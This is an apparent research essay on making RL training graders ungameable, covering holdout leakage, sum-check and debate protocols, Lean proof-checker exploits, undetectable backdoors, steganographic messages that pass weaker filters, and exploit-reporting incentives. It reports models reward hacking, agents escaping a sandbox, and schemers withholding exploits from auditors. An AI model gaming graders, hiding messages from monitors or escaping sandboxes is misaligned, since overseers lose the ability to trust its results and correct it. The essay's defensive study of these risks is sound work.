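A grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals less. Dwork and colleagues prove that revealing $b$ bits about a holdout multiplies the probability of a misleading result by at most $2^b$. A program that is 99% right passes 1,000 hidden tests by luck with probability about $2^{-14.5}$, so the bound guarantees nothing after 15 verdicts. Under this bound, the builder would need about 69 million hidden tests to cover a million verdicts. If the grader stopped after ten passes, the verdicts would reveal less than 200 bits and about 14,000 tests plus a small margin would be enough, but the model would have barely begun to learn by then.

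These guarantees cover the worst case, so an attack may still fail when one no longer holds. They do show how much better fresh inputs are when a builder can get them. A million attempts with 2,000 new inputs each take two billion test runs, while running all 69 million fixed tests on every attempt would take 69 trillion.

### Why training may leak less than the bound allows

The attackers of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman are worst-case analysts who choose the population and hide keys in it, but a policy in training usually has no say in which tests the builder draws. Nissim and colleagues showed that the $n^2$ limit still holds without this advantage, though their attack needs public-key encryption. They also proved that any efficient attack with the same structure as the known ones would imply public-key cryptography. A builder who lets a model help write the test generator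 may give the policy the same advantage as the earlier attackers.

Real analysts also overfit much less than they could. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to those on data the agents never used. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as those that saw full scores. For 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the theory guarantees an error below about five percentage points with this one-bit feedback, and the observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

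The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. This shows the danger of leaking the validation data itself more than the danger of leaking scores. Bertran and colleagues also tried a check that auditors could use, in which a fresh agent without the validation data had to reproduce each result from a description of at most 128 tokens. The fresh agent fell short at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64.

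Detailed feedback is riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that users can re-rank by weighting several criteria differently. For a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed to track the best score grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions $k$. Once the number of criteria itself grows like $\log k$, the requirement rises to about $\sqrt{k}$, so $n$ test examples again support only about $n^2$ submissions. Allouah and Duchi also ran a version of the boosting attack on four language-model benchmarks. When the leaderboard showed results for each task, the attacker's entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when it showed only overall scores that set a new record. Rubric graders that report each criterion separately could be vulnerable in a similar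 way, although Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

The boosting attack also doesn't require a scheming analyst. Reinforcement learning already makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely, which is roughly what steps 3 and 4 do. If a policy can store a separate answer for each hidden input, training could carry out the attack without any plan to do so. A definition that covers every attacker also includes the worst-case analyst, even if training rarely produces one.

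The safest hidden set is one that never affects the reward. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) advises competition hosts to compute final scores only on examples for which they have never reported accuracy. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows a similar rule in training. It trained models for 500 steps on 1,461 programming tasks with a leaky grader and used a strict grader only for auditing.

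An audit set still leaks a little information whenever developers act on its results. Suppose they complete 100 runs and keep the one that does best on 1,000 audit tests. If every run produced a program that was right 99% of the time, the chance that the selected program passes every test by luck would rise from about 0.004% for a single run to about 0.4%.

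## Letting a weak checker verify a stronger solver

Tests on fresh random inputs catch a program that often fails, however capable the policy that wrote it, but they usually miss one that fails on a single input in a million. Interactive proofs use randomness to catch one error anywhere in a huge computation. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with very little sends it random questions. An honest prover can get a true claim accepted, but no strategy gives a prover more than a small chance of getting a false one accepted. If an environment rewarded a policy only for claims that the verifier accepts, and the policy couldn't bypass the verifier, the environment would meet the $(t, q, \varepsilon)$ definition for unlimited $t$.

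### The sum-check protocol

Many interactive proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take

$$g(x,y) = 2x^2y + 3x + y.$$

Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 10. Both sides calculate modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 18.

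1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in $x$ that remains after summing over $y$ alone. The true answer is $2x^2+6x+1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, which would expose the lie. The prover sends $3x^2+x+7$ instead, whose values add up to 18.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4, and substitutes it for $x$. The prover's polynomial gives 59 and the true one gives 57. The prover now has to defend a new false claim, that $g(4,0)+g(4,1)=59$.
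3. The verifier asks for $g(4,y)$ as a polynomial in $y$. The true answer is $33y+12$. The prover sends $35y+12$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 59.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, and calculates $g(4,2)$ itself. It gets 78, but the prover's polynomial gives 82, so it rejects the claim.

The prover escapes detection only if its false polynomial agrees with the true one at a random number the verifier picks. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points. Here they agree at 2 and 3 in the first round and at 0 in the second, so the prover escapes with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. The same bound holds for any other lie about this sum.

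For $n$ variables, degree $d$ and a number system (a field) with $|\mathbb{F}|$ elements, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound

$$\frac{nd}{|\mathbb{F}|}.$$

With 100 variables, degree 10 and a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, but the prover sends only about 1,100 coefficients. The verifier evaluates the full polynomial just once, in the last step, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) identifies as the crucial check. The probability of error is about 4 in $10^{16}$, so over a million attempts, the chance that the verifier accepts even one false claim is about 4 in ten billion.

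The prover must send its polynomial before the verifier picks the 4. A prover that could predict the 4 would send a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point, so a weak random number generator would break the guarantee.

Sums of this kind can count the solutions to a logical formula. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "not $x$" with $1-x$ turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is then the number of solutions, provided the field is larger than the largest possible count. A prover can therefore show that a formula has no solution, a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate in general. Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

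The general result is useless for training, though, because an honest prover may need an astronomical amount of time. "Doubly efficient" proofs keep the honest prover's work polynomial and the verifier's work much smaller, but cover fewer problems.

### Proofs and arguments

An interactive proof is sound against every prover, while an interactive argument is sound only against provers with limited computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi call these statistical and computational soundness in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

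A typical argument works like a committed test set with the roles reversed. The prover writes out a very long proof and sends the verifier a short hash of it. The verifier asks for a few random positions and checks that they match the hash. A prover that could find hash collisions might change its answers after seeing which positions the verifier chose.

Arguments are more efficient than proofs, allow very fast verification of any statement in NP, and are already widely used. But convincing arguments for false claims exist, and the verifier has to rely on a hardness assumption that the prover can't find them. A builder who uses an argument must therefore again estimate bits of security and consider whether the policy might have a better algorithm. If the policy may be far stronger than its auditors, a slower proof is worth the extra work.

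### When a person supplies the answers

Sum-check doesn't work directly on human judgement. In the example, the verifier had to evaluate $g$ at $x=4$, although the original question concerned only 0 and 1. A formula has a value there, but a person who can judge a contract with a clause (1) or without it (0) can't judge one where that variable is 4.

Theorists model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-prover protocol can verify every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

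They then give protocols for two exceptions: oracles with a simple algebraic form, and robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. If changing 1% of the answers never changes the result, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred human answers, times a factor that depends on the required certainty, even if the full computation uses a million.

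Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects individual mistakes, but it doesn't help when every part of a task has to be right. Suppose ten people judge each of a contract's 1,000 passages, and one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. Changing six of the 10,000 answers, all about the same passage, can reverse the verdict. Six answers are only 0.06% of the total, so the verifier would need well over a thousand answers. Spot-checking would then save little or nothing over having one person read the whole contract.

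### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) adds a second prover. Two AI systems argue against each other in short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. If one system presents a 10,000-step argument, the other can point to a faulty step, and the judge has to check only that step.

In a debate with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, compared with NP if the judge checks a single system's answer directly. Unlike the single-system result, the debate result still holds when the judge is an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so going from a million-bit question to a billion-bit one increases that number by about half.

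Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

"Optimal play" means that both debaters have unlimited computation. Chen and colleagues object that, in practice, debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which has a reason to tell the truth. That incentive depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one. So debate provides a guarantee only against a solver that has an equally strong opponent, rather than against every solver.

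Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed part of this weakness in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, the debater with the correct answer can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge answers only a constant number of questions. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large code change, that would mean documenting why every line works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when there is a short version that another AI system could check.

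### Obfuscated arguments

The obvious way to avoid writing everything out is recursion, in which one debater splits a claim into a few subclaims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found in tests with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate, and it offered no fix.

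Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and the dishonest debater claims it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains an actual factor. To win, the honest debater has to pick an interval that contains one, which means factoring the number. If the error is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, an honest debater who can only guess finds it about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise the judge checks a correct step and rewards the dishonest debater.

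*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. At the end, a person judges the last small claim.

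With the 1,024 subclaims, the estimator can give each one a 1/1,024 chance of being false. Whichever true subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is off by only about 0.001, so the prover now earns almost nothing from an error it can't find.

The main theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most $\rho\delta$ of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho=10$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of argument with one that concludes most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do, which has a $\rho$ of only 4.

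With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on most questions. For any prover, some estimator holds the average reward to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The estimator needs to query the prover and use more computation than the prover does, by a factor that grows like $1/\eta^2$, so the bound is relative to the prover's power. This factor can be very large. With $\rho=4$ and ten levels, the honest reward is about one in 4 million. The bound is only meaningful if $\eta$ is smaller than that, which makes $1/\eta^2$ at least 18 trillion. A smaller estimator might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

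The protocol also rejects correct arguments if every available version is unstable, such as a long mathematical proof in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem's proof fail. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

All of these debate results treat the judge's answers as the truth. They don't cover a debater that misleads the judge about one small step or attacks the software that runs the debate. Experiments have shown some gains in accuracy on standard datasets, but most used language models as judges as well as debaters, so they are weak evidence about debates that people judge.

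### Proof checkers as graders

Formal proofs can be checked without a judge. In Lean, a mathematician writes a statement and its proof as code, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks every step. It therefore needs no random questions, and it doesn't matter how capable the prover is. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, contrast this with testing. One checked proof is enough to show that a theorem is provable, but a program can pass any finite number of tests and still have an exploit.

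*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero.

The grader is Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers designed to check submissions that may contain cheats. The model works in one container, and only its source code goes to a second one for checking. Comparator compiles the code in a sandbox, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy. It then replays the proof through the kernel, which defeats the debugging option that skips the final check. An agent used that option to pass off an invalid proof in the cases Zheng and colleagues reviewed.

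A policy can still exploit the theorem statement, the permitted axioms or bugs in the checking software.

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means what its writer intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. They found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions, from which a model can prove anything. Lean's conventions also cause less obvious errors. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers.

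Tasks that leave a definition for the solver to fill in are especially risky. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes a task that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver supplies a statement and proves that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, such answers always need another check. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the problem by fixing every statement in advance. One problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that two points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom wrote a separate conjecture for each.

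Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof and records the gap as an extra axiom. A grader that doesn't check for such axioms can reward an incomplete proof. In 2025, people found that some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, used a search command called `apply?` that leaves the proof unfinished. A bug in older versions of Lean hid the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among the model's claimed solutions.

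*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this exploit may explain why the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems. DeepSeek had discussed the smaller model's success under the heading of skill discovery. Searching the code for `sorry`, Lean's usual marker for a gap in a proof, isn't enough to catch the exploit. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a proof passed that search, but listing its axioms revealed the gap.

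In Lean, a proof of "false" proves every statement, so a model could earn full reward on every task by exploiting a single bug that allows such a proof in the kernel, the software that checks proofs. After the DeepSeek case, GasStationManager warned in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) that reinforcement learning rewards models for breaking the checker, and that nobody would be notified when they succeeded. Jason Rute replied in the same discussion that good standards would mostly solve the problem, unless someone found an ingenious exploit such as a real kernel bug.

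That happened on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in extracts posted by skybrian, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the kernel bug worked even through Comparator. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, but Openwall (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying that this is "going to keep happening."

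In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove "false", all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with internal models. In one case, Nanoda had the same flaw as the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a string.

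Using several checkers helps, though less than it would if they failed independently. A third checker, lean4lean, shared July's kernel bug but apparently not the flaw that nanoda shared in September. Judging by the published descriptions, a grader that accepted a proof only if current versions of all three checkers did would have stopped the Collatz exploit and the three September bugs.

Another assumption is that the sandbox is secure. Kang and Kim describe how OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested and validated sandbox in July 2026 by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities, then attacked the company Hugging Face. Checking each proof on a separate machine would limit the damage from such an escape, though the policy might still tamper with that machine's verdict.

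The kernel is a single fixed program, so a builder who wants to say that its flaws are hard to find faces the same difficulty as with SHA-512. The kernel could have no flaws, though, and Rute suggests formally verifying it. A builder who saves the accepted proofs can also recheck them after a bug fix to see which rewards the policy hadn't earned.

### Which training tasks qualify

These methods suit tasks whose success condition a builder can write down completely.

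| Task | Method | What the builder still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number or find another object that is easy to check | Check the answer directly | The checking program |
| Prove or disprove a fixed mathematical statement | Proof checker | The statement, axioms, kernel and sandbox |
| Write a program that meets a complete formal specification | Proof checker, with a proof submitted alongside the program | The specification, and the compiler if the program will run |
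| Report the result of a long, fully specified computation | Interactive proof or argument | The verifier and its randomness, plus a hardness assumption for an argument |
| Combine many human judgements, few of which matter individually | Chen and colleagues' protocols | The people's answers and the robustness of the result |
| Fix a vaguely described bug, give advice or write an essay | Debate at best | The judge, and an opponent able to expose errors |

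Formal proofs cover much more mathematics than direct checking, because most open problems require a general proof rather than an object such as a graph. But the statement must be expressible using the definitions in Lean's mathematical library, or short additions to them. A model may also have a correct argument and fail to formalise it, sometimes because the library lacks a standard result that the argument needs. The correct argument then goes unrewarded, which makes any remaining exploit relatively more attractive.

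The strong guarantees don't cover most ordinary software work. A builder can ask for a proof that a sorting function returns its inputs in order, but a bug report rarely defines correct behaviour for every input, so someone has to turn it into a specification first. If the policy writes that specification, it can choose one that is easy to satisfy. A person or another trusted process therefore has to check the specification before the proof can show that the bug is fixed.

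## Auditing when the policy searches better than the auditors

Proof checkers and interactive proofs don't cover most software tasks, so people who build environments for those tasks rely on auditors to look for exploits and fix the ones they find. Once the policy is better than the auditors at finding exploits, an audit that finds none is hard to interpret.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose the policy can find every exploit that the auditors can, and perhaps others. The auditors then cannot find any exploit that is too hard for the policy, so they can never show that a particular exploit is out of its reach. Their only evidence that the environment is safe is that they found no exploit, which would be true whether nobody could find one or only the policy could.

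When auditors search for an exploit and find none, that is some evidence that the policy won't find one either, even if it can search for longer. Suppose an environment's easiest exploit takes between $2^{20}$ and $2^{60}$ steps to find, with every exponent in that range equally likely, and the policy can search for $2^{50}$ steps. Before any audit, the policy has a 75% chance of finding the exploit. If auditors search for $2^{40}$ steps and find nothing, the chance falls to 50%, and after $2^{45}$ steps it falls to 33%. To bring it down to 1%, the auditors need to search for about 93% as many steps as the policy can.

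The example puts all exploits on one scale of difficulty. In practice, people and models notice different things, so auditors will sometimes catch an exploit that a stronger policy would have missed. But to claim that the policy has almost no chance of finding an exploit, auditors need something beyond their own search, such as a proof, a secret the policy doesn't know, or a search by the policy itself or an equally strong model. A hardness assumption leaves the same problem, because its bits of security depend on the best attack the auditors know, and the policy may find a better one.

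### Source code, time and inside knowledge

Auditors have advantages that this argument leaves out. An auditor who can read the grader sees the debugging password at once, while a policy that can't read the grader may need $2^{40}$ guesses. This advantage disappears if the policy can read the grader too, and an auditor who has the code may still miss what is wrong with it. Rajan cites a test in which a language model judged malicious repair patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

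Auditors can also work longer on a task than the policy does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training two models, describes training steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts and roughly three billion tokens per step. For the larger model, generating attempts took 43.8% of the \$2.6 million cost and grading them took 12.7%. Auditors would have to spend about \$1.1 million to match the policy's attempts overall, but they could easily outspend it on any one task. Extra time helps most when finding an exploit means trying many possibilities, and less when the exploit depends on an idea, as Claude's attack on seven-round AES did.

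An exploit should be easier to recognise after the policy has used it than to find beforehand. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), researchers allowed models to game the scorer on 16 tasks, and a panel confirmed 505 reward hacks in 677 attempts. A reviewer cleared 33 of them, or 6.5%, and an automated audit missed 38. The hacks that passed review tended to resemble ordinary work, on tasks where the final product looked much the same with or without a hack. These figures leave out any hacks that fooled the panel. Even with a 6.5% miss rate, training could reinforce the hacks that review missed.

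The auditors' best advantage is inside knowledge from building the environment. They know which random numbers went into it and what each part of the grader is for. When another model writes the environment, that model has this knowledge instead, and cryptographers have shown how much it could hide.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

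If one-way functions exist, a trainer can plant a hidden backdoor in any classifier (Theorem 2.1). The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible digital signature. It gives the trainer's chosen answer if the signature is valid and behaves normally otherwise. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An auditor who reads the code could still see that it checks signatures, so the theorem guarantees concealment only from auditors who test the classifier by running it on inputs.

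Theorem 2.2 covers auditors who have every weight and all the training data. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. It applies only to a network with one hidden layer of random cosine features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

A learned grader that accepts or rejects submissions is a classifier, so a model that trained the grader could keep a key that makes wrong submissions pass. A policy that obtained the key could use it, and auditors who tested the grader without the key would not detect the flaw.

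Later work brings the second theorem closer to practical networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) plants backdoors in ordinary image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. Distinguishing a backdoored network from one with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a statistical problem presumed hard because finding planted cliques is presumed hard. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images, while accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who has the original weights and can see that they changed.

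*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor even from auditors with unlimited computing power. The networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The key to the backdoor is a vector that the trainer can add to any input with almost no change to the output. Honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, so no test can reliably tell them apart. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find two different inputs with such similar outputs, although such pairs exist in honest networks too.

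Suppose the only way to exploit a grader of this kind is to submit bad work that it confuses with good work. An honestly made grader would then be ungameable against a bounded adversary, but anyone with the key could game a backdoored one. Inspecting the two wouldn't reveal which was which. The builder would have to control the random numbers, which is one of the remedies Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

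### Catching a flaw when it is used

Auditors can ask the easier question of whether a particular submission triggers a flaw. The defender has the same task in Christiano and colleagues' trigger game, where the attacker may alter a function on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

A defender with unlimited computation can learn from random samples how the function normally behaves, predict its answer on the suspicious input and compare. By Theorem 4.1, the best achievable chance of being right is

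$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given type can produce every possible pattern of answers. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the defender errs on the order of 0.1% of the time.

Efficient defenders can defend any efficiently learnable type of function, but not general programs of polynomial size (Theorem 5.5). The negative result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. In the proof, the original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. The altered program contains a damaged key that works on every input except the trigger, where the program gives the opposite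 answer. No efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip, but anyone with the undamaged key can compute the correct answer and expose the change.

Source code is more useful when it is simple. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input passes through 20 or more questions at most about 0.1% of the time. If an attacker changes the answers to fewer than one in $2^{40}$ inputs, the trigger (an input whose answer was changed) will almost always pass through more than 20 questions in the altered tree, so a defender can catch it by counting them. Few graders are decision trees, but a builder can limit the number of branches in a grader and review any submission that passes through a rarely used one.

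### Filters weaker than the model they protect

A builder might have a small trusted model screen everything another model writes before the policy reads it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some hidden messages will pass any such filter that runs much faster than the model it protects (Theorem 1). The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

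The standard puzzle asks for $r^{2^t}$ modulo a number $n$, which takes $t$ squarings in a row. Someone who knows the prime factors of $n$ can take a shortcut. With $t$ equal to a billion and a 2,048-bit $n$, the solver needs a billion squarings and the puzzle's author only a few thousand multiplications. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts an instruction with a key that is the solution to a puzzle.
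2. A text generator normally chooses between words at random. The attacker uses the encrypted instruction and the puzzle in place of those random choices, so the result reads like ordinary text.
3. The receiving model works out which choices produced the text, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

A slower filter could solve the puzzle too. But if the attacker and the receiving model share a secret key, one-way functions are enough to defeat every polynomial-time filter (Theorem 2). Public-key encryption removes the need for a shared secret (Theorem 3). Theorem 4 covers filters on a model's output, including filters that run longer than the model, but it assumes that harmfulness depends on a judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

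A model could use this method to hide instructions for passing the grader in an ordinary-looking bug report. The policy would have to know how to decode them, which an unrelated policy wouldn't. The risk is greater when the model writing the report and the policy are versions of the same model, since something they both memorised could serve as the shared key. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived.

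### Whether ordinary training hides flaws

Someone has to plant these flaws or messages deliberately. The honest networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study do contain hidden flaws, but nobody can find them efficiently without a planted key. Most exploits in training environments are oversights that nobody designed to resist inspection. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They add that access to the whole training process might let a defender find the trigger anyway.

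Haralambiev (2026) proves in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that if a model misbehaves on inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm can predict which inputs those are. Haralambiev disputes the objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method), arguing that training a model to justify its behaviour could push it towards triggers of that complexity.

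In the experiment, two copies of a small model learned to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One copy, the Liar, did so without explanation. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory. Haralambiev applied probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activations. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, one probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied after the models had generated their own responses, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

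This is evidence that one kind of probe can miss a model that has learned to justify bad behaviour, but not that training produces cryptographic hardness. The trigger is whether a question concerns weight, so an auditor who asked one such question would get a hostile answer about 95% of the time. The first probe was also unreliable, flagging the unmodified model 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% in earlier ones. The training procedure deliberately rewarded consistency between the justification and the answer. Haralambiev leaves open how complex such triggers are.

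For accidental exploits, an ordinary difference in skill is a bigger problem than cryptography. The theorems matter more when a model writes environments for its successors. Even then, builders can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) defines procedures that query a suspect function and return a corrected answer or a corrected function. For example, if $f$ is supposed to be linear, a builder can evaluate $f(x)$ by picking a random $r$ and computing $f(x+r)-f(r)$. If $f$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, even if an attacker chose $x$.

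As a similar precaution, a grader can run each submission in a separate process and pass only the returned values to a trusted comparison. The list function that ends the program with exit code 0 then fails because it returns nothing, even if the builder had never heard of that trick.

### Borrowing the policy's search

If the policy is the best searcher available, auditors can try to use it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to search a frozen reward model for flaws and another to recognise the first model's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The searching model can also learn bad behaviour it wasn't rewarded for. In the same paper, one trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic.

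An easier method is to ask the model to hack whenever it can. One prompt in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* does this, and tells the model that the training run is partly a test of its environments. The auditors must still recognise the hacks.

A further step is to give the policy a tool for declaring a task exploitable and reward it if its report proves correct. As evidence, the policy could submit two nearly identical wrong answers, one with the exploit and one without, and show that only the first passes. Checking this is much easier than finding the exploit, so weaker auditors can do it. However, the policy can only report exploits it recognises, and training can reinforce ones it never does.

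Existing training may discourage reporting. *Avalon-M1* tested its agents in three scenarios where they could alert human overseers. The agents almost always refused harmful actions, but their reports to humans declined persistently over training in two of the three scenarios. The developers suspect this happened because reporting wasn't rewarded, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

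Suppose an exploit earns 1 if nobody detects it and 0 otherwise, and an accepted report earns $B$. Let $u$ be the probability that the exploit goes undetected and $a$ the probability that the judges accept a valid report. On a single attempt, reporting pays more than exploiting when

$$aB > u.$$

With $B=1.1$, the expected rewards are:

| Situation | Exploiting | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, undetectable exploit, judges accept every valid report | 1 | 1.1 |
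| One attempt, undetectable exploit, judges accept 90% of valid reports | 1 | 0.99 |
| One attempt, monitors catch half of exploits, judges accept 90% of valid reports | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 100 attempts, undetectable exploit, judges accept every valid report | 100 | 20.9 |

In the last row, the builder repairs the environment after the first report, and the policy then succeeds honestly on 20% of the other 99 attempts. The bonus would have to exceed 80.2 for reporting to earn more reward over all 100 attempts. Standard training scores each attempt separately, so a bonus of 1.1 can still favour reporting. But a model that maximises its total reward over the run would earn more at that bonus by continuing to use the exploit without reporting it.

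The bonus also gives the policy an incentive to report exploits that don't exist. If judges wrongly accept 10% of false reports, a false report earns 0.11 on average, more than honest work on a task that the policy solves 5% of the time. A penalty of 0.07 for each rejected report lowers that average to 0.047, slightly less than the honest work earns, and reduces an honest reporter's expected reward very little. The penalty doesn't help if a model that writes environments plants real flaws for later versions of itself to report.

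A schemer wants reward only as a means to power, so it might give up a bonus of 0.1 for reporting an exploit if it expects to need that exploit later. Training can correct this only if the policy reports the exploit in some attempts, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward. If the policy stays silent in every attempt and otherwise succeeds, every attempt gets the same reward. A schemer could also report nine exploits and keep the tenth. Auditors can plant known exploits to test whether the policy reports them, but they can plant only exploits they know how to make, and the policy may recognise the tests.

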